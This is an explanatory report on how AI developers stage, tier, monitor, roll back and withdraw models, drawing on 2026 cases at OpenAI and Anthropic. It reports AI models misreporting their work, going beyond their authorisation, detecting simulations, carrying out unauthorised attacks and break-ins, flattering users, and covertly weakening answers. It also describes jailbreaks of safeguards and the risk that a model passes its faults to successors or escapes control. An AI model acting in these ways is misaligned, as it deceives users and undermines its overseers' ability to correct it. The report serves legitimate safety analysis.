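If a fault appears in each conversation independently with probability p, then n conversations are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that it appears at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of missing it in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the developer needs this to fall to 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. For a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations, that means about 300,000 conversations. After only 100,000, the chance of having seen it is 63%.

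The table applies this to a service with 100 million conversations a day that sends 1% of them to the new model.

| Fault appears once in | Conversations for a 95% chance | Time needed at 1% of traffic | Cases per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 minutes | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 hours | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 30 million | 30 days | 10 |
| 100 million | 300 million | 300 days | 1 |

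A trial limited to staff produces far fewer conversations. If 5,000 employees each have 20 conversations a day with the model, they need three days to find the fault in the second row and 300 days to find the one in the third. Ten cases a day may be tolerable if the fault only annoys people, but one may be too many if the model gives usable instructions for a weapon. Developers won't find that kind of fault by waiting for it to appear in a trial of reasonable length, so they have to search for it deliberately, with testers who try to provoke it.

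A trial in which a fault never appears can only put an upper limit on how often it occurs. After 300,000 conversations without the fault, the developer can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 100,000 conversations. At full release, a rate just below that would still produce nearly a thousand cases a day.

A small trial also limits how many cases occur while staff respond to a fault. If they need two days to confirm the fault in the second row and withdraw the model, about 2,000 cases occur in that time at full release, compared with about 20 at 1% of traffic.

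### Faults that early use misses

The formula gives the chance that a fault appears, but someone also has to recognise and report it. If people do so in only one case in 20, the developer needs 20 times as many conversations, or 6 million for a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations. Users may not report a fault at all if they find it pleasant. In 2025, a small user test did not stop OpenAI from releasing an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o, because the people who tried the update liked it.

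Early users may also differ from later ones. For example, a fault might appear once in every thousand conversations with children, who will eventually account for 5% of conversations. Over all traffic, it would appear once in 20,000 conversations, so 60,000 should be enough to find it. But if the early users are all adult programmers, even six million conversations will not reveal it. Developers can avoid this particular problem by choosing the trial group at random from all users instead of relying on volunteers or paying enthusiasts.

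Conversations in a trial aren't independent when the same people have most of them. If a fault affects one user in 10,000 and appears every time that person uses the model, the developer needs about 30,000 different users to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected user. A trial with 300,000 conversations has only a 26% chance if 3,000 heavy users account for all of them.

Choosing early users at random does not expose attacks that people are holding back. Someone with a good jailbreak has a reason to save it until the model is widely available and harder for the developer to withdraw. A short trial also does not reveal faults that develop over months of use or depend on many copies running at once. For example, OpenAI's agents used a shared server as a message board, which might never have happened in a trial with a handful of agents.

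Developers can use simulation to test a model on more traffic without putting anyone at risk. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the company's internal traffic on Codex, its coding tool. However, a model that detects a simulation may behave differently in real use, and AISI found that Astra often appeared to detect when it was in a simulation.

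### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and build into ChatGPT and Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work.

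Overstepping and misreporting are worse together than either is alone. A user can correct an agent that oversteps and says so, but may never learn that anything needs correcting if the agent also misreports its work.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. This is evidence that a company can stop a release despite commercial pressure. However, neither Rai nor Jackson gives a score or a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell.

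They also can't tell whether a different test would have stopped the previous model. On the day of the announcement, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own alignment tests had found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break restrictions. Both results may be correct because the tests covered different situations, but a model could pass a release gate based on one test and fail a gate based on the other.

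OpenAI kept the base model of GPT-6.1 for use in later versions. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that Astra produces better documents and does better on professional work, but gives no results on scope or honesty, the two areas where faults had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. OpenAI had also recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, having cut off their internet access.

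### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced delays at several steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

Some new frontier models had been held back at the last stage before general release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic's classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company had also restricted an earlier stage, limiting its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

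*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the essay in which the six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Johnson, whose headline also mentions the six weeks, treats them as a delay to a release. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory.

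The fourth measure is a trial in which Anthropic, for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), staff may still use the model for security and safety research once they have cleared it for internal use. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to examine a new model before it helps build the next one.

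A fixed wait ends on a set date whether or not anyone has learned anything, so it works as a gate only if staff study the model during that time and someone can extend the wait based on what they find. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, with a qualified agency able to lengthen the period. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the gap between his recommendation and Anthropic's own 14-day wait to pressure from competition and investors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time.

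In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up while AI research becomes automated, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay. These figures are medians of wide distributions from one group's model. Even so, a short wait applied to every new model seems to do more than a single longer delay to one training run.

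Outsiders can check little of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. But it acknowledges that the company had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. So Anthropic probably did postpone something, while its main products were still reaching customers.

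### Who should be able to stop a release

In each of these cases the developer set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 but objects to leaving such decisions to private companies, because each gains from selling the best model and its rivals may be less careful. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block internal training and use, as well as releases, through a defined administrative procedure.

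Lifland supports that power but doubts that a procedure can remove the contested judgements, because nobody yet knows how to assess these risks reliably. An official would face the same uncertain evidence as the company, but would have less to gain from reading it favourably. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries more about the evidence. He writes that the leading companies already test their models before release, and that a company could write its required risk report so as to pass if it wanted to. An outside authority would therefore need its own access to the model as well as the power to say no. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and other organisations what it calls employee-like access, though Zvi says the companies are not granting the full access that phrase implies.

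### Can delaying public release do harm?

The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* (AI Futures Notes, summer 2026) argues that a gate before public release may be in the wrong place. It recommends against delaying release unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

One argument is that a safety check just before release can come too late. When a company uses a model for AI research, that model helps build a more capable successor. If the first model has the wrong goals, it may pass them on. By the time the company asks whether the successor is safe to release, the successor may be able to hide its faults, influence the decision or escape. The important choice came earlier, when the company gave the first model a large part in its research.

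Delaying release also has drawbacks. The company keeps using the model and may build better ones, so the gap between internal and public models grows. A few people then have abilities that nobody else does, and everyone else has less time to understand and respond to them. Outside researchers also cannot study the strongest models or use them for safety work. The author's main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had used internally since 24 February and had still not released to the public four months later.

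The events of that summer support the first half of the argument. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare's statistics portal were in internal use at OpenAI, so a gate before public release would not have stopped either break-in. The sampling arithmetic partly supports the second half. Staff find common faults quickly but might need most of a year to encounter one that appears once in ten million conversations. A trial on 1% of traffic would probably reveal it in a month. The developer therefore needs some public use to find faults, but not necessarily a full release. The author considers a release to selected partners much less valuable than a public one, because it does little to show society what the models can do.

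The case for delay is strongest where users themselves could do irreversible harm. The author accepts that delaying the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces that risk in the short term. The effect over the following years is less clear, because wide release also helps defenders and a sudden release after a long delay might catch everyone unprepared. Biological weapons are a harder case than cyberattacks because defence is probably more difficult, although refusals can block dangerous biology while hindering defenders less than they would in cybersecurity.

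Another reason to delay release is that rivals can use a public model to speed up their own research or train their models on its answers, which would shorten the time available to everyone. The author thinks this may be the strongest reason for delay, but still judges, with little confidence, that the benefits of release are greater. The essay includes no measurements of either the benefits or the harms.

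Another reason to wait is that customers come to depend on a released model. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra to everyone in October, the company would have had to withdraw it while people were using it for work. A known fault that mainly affects customers, such as misreporting completed tasks, is a good reason to hold a model back even if the gap grows for seven weeks.

The essay's condition seems right for a model that might corrupt its successors, and Anthropic's November measures partly meet it by limiting internal use as well as release. But two weeks without capability research would have closed little of the four-month gap that opened with Mythos. The author would prefer to reverse the order for models close to automating AI research, releasing them to the public before the company uses them to build their successors. Companies would then encounter a new model's faults in lower-stakes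 work first, but they would give up their head start.

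## Tiered access

Under tiered access, a developer gives different groups different capabilities or safeguards at the same time. These differences may be permanent, whereas in a staged release everyone eventually gets the same model. Tiered access suits abilities that are as useful to a criminal as to a hospital's security team, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software.

### Lending a model instead of publishing it

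Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a model is both information and a tool, so a developer can keep the weights private and let people use the model remotely. He called this structured access. The developer controls who may use the model and for what, and prevents users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own copy.

He considered the alternative of publishing only the harmless parts of a system but argued that this rarely works, because people who know enough to use a tool well usually know enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code that produces text, because its replies were often offensive. Users had no working chatbot unless they found substitute code online, which gave them all of it. The researchers also couldn't take back what they had published or control who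 passed it on.

Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI generally allowed uses such as extracting keywords, banned spam, and judged sensitive uses case by case. Shevlane mentioned tiers for different kinds of user only in passing, but they have since become the usual way to release a model with dangerous cybersecurity abilities.

### How one model serves several tiers

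Each request includes a credential that identifies the account. The developer's servers look up the account's tier, apply that tier's safeguards, run the model, and record the exchange. This requires the developer to check who its users are, decide who is eligible for each tier, log which tier each request used, and be able to revoke access.

The simplest way to create tiers is to change the classifiers around the model and leave its weights alone. A developer can also train the model to refuse more or less broadly depending on a setting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company trained the model this way so that it could apply a stricter boundary to users flagged as high-risk. Finally, the developer can fine-tune a separate version for trusted users, but then has to test and repair that version separately.

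Removing the classifiers may achieve little if the model still refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models respond to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with the outer safeguards removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had fine-tuned from Sol partly to refuse less, responded to 95.0%. For these requests, nearly all of Sol's refusals came from its training.

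### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that supply critical software. Anthropic thought at the time that no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Less than three months later, it released a model of the same class to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

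The public model, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June. When its classifiers detect cybersecurity requests, or most biology and chemistry requests, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. The same happens with suspected distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). Anthropic says that in its early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, was the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Everyone who already had Mythos Preview, including the Glasswing partners, could upgrade to it. Anthropic planned to add more partners in consultation with the US government and to open a programme that security organisations could apply to join. The launch announcement contains no detailed eligibility criteria and no rules for removing a partner.

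Anthropic also planned a tier for selected life scientists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards still on. In one of its tests, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. That ability could help a gene-therapy researcher or someone designing a dangerous virus. The researcher doesn't need help with hacking, so it makes sense to lift safeguards separately for each field.

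For both models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. The main purpose is to detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic says it uses these records only for safety, logs every time a person reads them, and deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases.

Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so only Fable's safeguards separate the public from the capabilities Glasswing partners have. A jailbreak that defeated all the cybersecurity safeguards would give any customer roughly the same access as the partners. Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. The separation is therefore probably strong but not permanent.

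### GPT-6 Astra and the Daybreak programme

OpenAI runs its cybersecurity tiers through a programme called Daybreak. On 10 August 2026 it created two of these tiers, Daybreak Blue for ordinary defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as developing exploits to test a system.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely but to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first, followed by Daybreak Blue users. Astra went on sale on 3 September. At the end of November, Blue users outside organisations approved for Red still had Astra's standard safeguards, and OpenAI was still working on reducing their refusals. Access had widened mainly through Red, which individuals cannot apply for.

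| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any customer with the model | Approved adults and organisations | Approved businesses |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
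| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

The access tier can greatly affect which tasks a model will carry out. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote exploits, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them.

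An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check, and sign in with extra account security that includes a physical security key. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different process for organisations. An outside company, Persona, verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable for Blue, Red or both. Organisations with Red must use single sign-on, which lets an employer manage its staff's logins in one place. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses.

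Approval doesn't change anything until an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular employees or projects. Many users must also turn it on for the task. This limits how many employees at an approved company work with weaker safeguards, and for how much of their work. Customers may use Daybreak only for their own internal security work, on systems they own or have permission to test.

Individuals lose access if they turn off the extra account security or no longer have a qualifying key. To get it back, they must fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI can also retire a single restricted model. It will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and has told customers still using it to move to a newer model.

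### What tiers add to correction

Tiers let a developer monitor the riskiest use closely. In the earlier example, monitoring a whole service produced about 100,000 false alarms a day. Suppose a restricted tier has only 10,000 conversations a day. Legitimate security work looks a lot like an attack, so the monitor might wrongly flag 5% of those conversations. That would produce 500 false alarms a day, which five or six full-time reviewers could check at five minutes each. The developer also knows who holds each account, so it can ask the customer what the work was for.

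A developer can also close one tier and leave the others running, but only if it has already sorted its users by whatever determines who must lose access. In June 2026 Anthropic had to suspend both Fable and Mythos for everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time. The tiers were more useful when service resumed. The US government approved a set of American organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic had restored their access to Mythos 5 by 30 June, a day before Fable returned to the public. Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards, probably because a short list of known organisations is much easier to approve than the public.

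Closing a tier does not fix a fault in weights that all tiers share. If the restricted version of a model misreports its own work, for example, the public version probably will too. Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions, which matters more when the outer safeguards are weaker. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that users set. According to ETV Bharat, it avoided exploiting services outside those limits in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI tested its own product, and agents may behave differently on a real customer's network.

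### Vetting mistakes and stolen accounts

Any check will reject some honest people and admit some dishonest ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a restricted tier and 20 of them are attackers. A check that stops 90% of attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants will let in two attackers and turn away 499 honest people. Only 18 of the 517 people it rejects are attackers.

Now suppose thieves take over one in a thousand approved accounts each year. With nearly 9,500 approved accounts, that is about nine a year, several times as many as the check let through. Better account protection would then help more than stricter vetting, and every account added to the tier would increase the risk.

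OpenAI's security keys help prevent account theft because the secret that signs the user in stays on the physical key, so a thief can't copy it or trick the user into typing it on a fake website. But a key doesn't stop someone from lending out the account, and software that uses the API signs in with a text credential that can leak. GPT-6 Cyber's list of approved internet addresses makes a leaked credential much harder to use. If a thief does get access, the logs may mislead investigators at first because they show the approved customer's name, not the thief's.

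Some people get access without OpenAI checking them. OpenAI runs a separate partner programme for security companies that want to build its Daybreak models into products for their own customers. It reviews these companies and helps them build in safeguards, but largely relies on them to judge whether their customers can be trusted.

OpenAI has also taken access away by mistake. A technical fault in its identity checks led it to remove Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts and ask their owners to reapply. In the forum post *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user reports losing access because of the fault after more than a month of approved use. The user verified again as instructed but was told the account was ineligible, and support staff said they could not restore the earlier result. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared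 from my account*, a user reports losing access after one day with no explanation. These complaints are unverified and don't show how common such errors are, but OpenAI admits the fault. Someone defending a live system would need a faster way to appeal.

### Defenders outside the favoured tiers

People who never qualify face a larger burden. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, and that OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder them at launch. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a complaint from security researchers that even Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage. Attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed while the researchers wait for approval.

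People without access still benefit when approved users find and repair flaws in shared software. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began fixing them soon after OpenAI reported them. Those fixes benefit every Firefox user, but they don't protect a small company's in-house software, which somebody would have to test separately.

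The developer also gains a lot of power by choosing who gets the strongest tools. OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), so it has a commercial reason to favour large customers. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees access to Daybreak. However, it considers, among other things, how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. This criterion is a sensible way to share out scarce access, but it favours big, well-known organisations over small ones that are just as trustworthy.

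Shevlane anticipated this criticism and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, just as governments already ban shops from selling alcohol to children. He also doubted that open release would spread power evenly. Open release lets people use a model without giving them a say in how others use it, and people who are already powerful may benefit most. For instance, an employee can't use a workplace surveillance system to monitor their boss.

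That last argument works well for surveillance but less well for finding software flaws, since a small firm could use a flaw-finding tool to protect its own systems. His proposal for outside rules is stronger, though the US government's role in approving Mythos users is a poor model for it. Government approval limited Anthropic's discretion, but it had no public criteria and gave partners still waiting at the end of June no obvious way to appeal.

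### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Customers who are refused access to a tier know about it, but when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also restricted some users without telling them when the restriction applied. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces the resulting dispute to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card. If Fable detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it would give a deliberately weakened answer with no visible sign to the user. Requests about cybersecurity and biology instead produced a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

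Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the hidden limits supported the claim that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. By the day after the launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible, which addressed the objection to secrecy. Howard's objection about power still applied because Anthropic kept the restriction.

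There is a reasonable case for hiding such a limit. A determined user who sees a block knows the prompt has failed and can keep rewording it until it works. A weakened answer reveals less and may waste a rival's time. Goldman quotes Anthropic's explanation that enforcing the restriction "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

But hiding the limit also prevents the developer from finding its own mistakes. Classifiers flag some innocent requests, and a user who doesn't know their request was flagged can't report the error or switch to another model. The weakened answer may end up in working software, or in a safety study that then underestimates what the model can do. The system card made the uncertainty worse in one respect, because its readers had reason to suspect any poor answer about AI development.

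A developer can keep its detection methods secret and still tell users when it has restricted an answer, as Anthropic already did for cybersecurity and biology. Determined users will learn something from each notice, but that seems acceptable if it lets people trust the answers they get. Anthropic's quick reversal suggests it came to a similar view. However, most of the critics were the kind of people the limit affected, and nobody has published evidence of how well the limit worked.

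OpenAI's stricter boundary for high-risk accounts raises a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI does not say in either of its September announcements whether it tells those users they are in a stricter group, but they can see each refusal and take the question elsewhere.

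## Rollback and withdrawal

Rollback means replacing a deployed model version with an earlier one. Withdrawal means ending access to a model, for some users or all, with or without a replacement. A developer may need either when a fault is in weights that every tier shares, since retraining may take weeks.

### What a rollback needs

To roll back a model, the developer needs to have kept an earlier version that it has good reason to think is safer. The version just before the update may not be, because a fault can exist before anyone discovers it. For example, a jailbreak found in the newest model may also work on the previous one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest withdrawing earlier versions too when it is unclear whether rolling back would solve the problem. Staff can check each stored version by running the test that exposed the fault.

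A developer needs more than the old weights to roll back a model. Each version works with its own classifiers, tool-use software, and system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation). A probe scores the activations inside one particular model, so its scores may mean little on another. If the developer restores the old weights but keeps the new probe, the rollback may remove a fault and also disable a safeguard.

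Storing old weights costs little compared with running them. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This keeps rollback possible and lets researchers check years later whether an old version had an unnoticed fault. It does not keep old models in service, and preparing a stored model to serve millions of people again may take a lot of work. The commitment also rules out destroying a released model, the most final correction on O'Brien and colleagues' list. If Anthropic withdraws a model as dangerous, it therefore has to protect the weights for as long as it keeps them.

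How fast a developer can roll back depends largely on spare computing capacity. Suppose 1,000 groups of servers each run a copy of the new version and 50 more groups are idle. The developer loads the old version onto the idle groups and moves a twentieth of the traffic to them, which frees 50 others for the next round. If each round takes an hour, the rollback takes 20 hours. With 200 idle groups, it would take five hours. If the old version needs 20% more computing per answer, the developer needs 1,200 groups but has only 1,050, so it has to turn away one request in eight.

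The developer also has to roll back or withdraw the model on every platform that hosts it. Many customers use a model through a cloud company's platform, and a rollback on the developer's own servers may leave the cloud copies running until someone switches them too. When Anthropic announced the return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave a date for its own products and said that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms would follow as quickly as possible. A similar lag during a withdrawal would leave the faulty model in use on those platforms.

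Some API customers use version pinning, which lets them request an exact, usually dated, version of a model instead of the newest one. If a bank has tested its software on the March version, pinning protects it from unexpected changes, including a faulty April update. But if the March version is faulty, the bank won't get the fix until it changes its settings or the developer overrides them.

After a developer withdraws a pinned version, it can respond to requests for that version with an error or send them to another version. An error stops the customer's software, while a switch keeps it running but may change its results without anyone noticing. An error is probably safer for software that checks drug doses, as long as the hospital's staff can do the check by hand, but a switch is fine for software that recommends films.

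For customers who can't tolerate an outage, O'Brien and colleagues suggest falling back on less capable systems or human operators. Those customers should test the fallback before they need it, since instructions written for one model often work less well on another.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI quickly rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, once it recognised that the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that its responses pleased users at the expense of honesty. The model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

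OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline of the update's release and rollback. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff spent the next two days watching early use and reading feedback, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

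A developer can change a system prompt quickly because it is only text. But changing the prompt does not remove the tendency the model learned in training, so OpenAI used the new prompt to limit the damage while it prepared the rollback.

The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI took about three to recognise the fault. A rollback ten times as fast would have saved less than a day, about as much as recognising the fault on Saturday would have. OpenAI had also released the update to everyone before the two days of close monitoring. If it had limited the update to a small share of users over the weekend, far fewer people would have received the flattering answers, though it might have received fewer complaints to learn from.

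The rollback also removed changes that OpenAI wanted to keep, including work on memory and more recent training data. The earlier version may have been sycophantic too, though less so, since OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed the flattery

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

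The automated tests before release covered areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but its release process had no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version. The users seemed to like the update. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings, and flattery could raise ratings in both training and the trial, so a trial that relied on them was a poor independent check.

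Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early and give direct feedback, which can identify flattery that a thumbs-up does not reveal.

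### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That week, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

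On Friday, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or take the models off the market. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that they had misunderstood the problem. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time, the company received an export-control order covering both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, wherever that person was.

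Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled Fable and Mythos for everyone that night. Claude Opus 4.8 and the company's other, less powerful models stayed available (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington on 15 June, and the two sides spoke almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Until then, the order had barred some of Anthropic's staff from using the models the company was supposed to make safer, which probably slowed the repair.

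The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5, which Anthropic had disabled 19 days earlier, returned to the public on 1 July with a new classifier.

### The dispute over the order

Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays two different accounts of that Friday from Politico. A senior White House official said the order was "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. A person familiar with Anthropic's position said the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without explaining the threat.

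The government's case went beyond the Amazon report. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. An unnamed official told Politico that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and believed there was enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official complained that Anthropic's response to the problem had damaged the government's trust.

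Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, adds that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable's safeguards does not explain it, because Mythos 5 did not have Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. But Albergotti's report relies on one unnamed person.

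Anthropic's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describes the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed as minor, already known, and ones that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic's later tests supported this. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but argues that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if officials applied that standard across the industry.

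Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi quotes her explanation that the researchers used software with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the software for security problems but agreed to do ordinary repair work on it, and the researchers turned the results into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris thought this should never have led to export controls.

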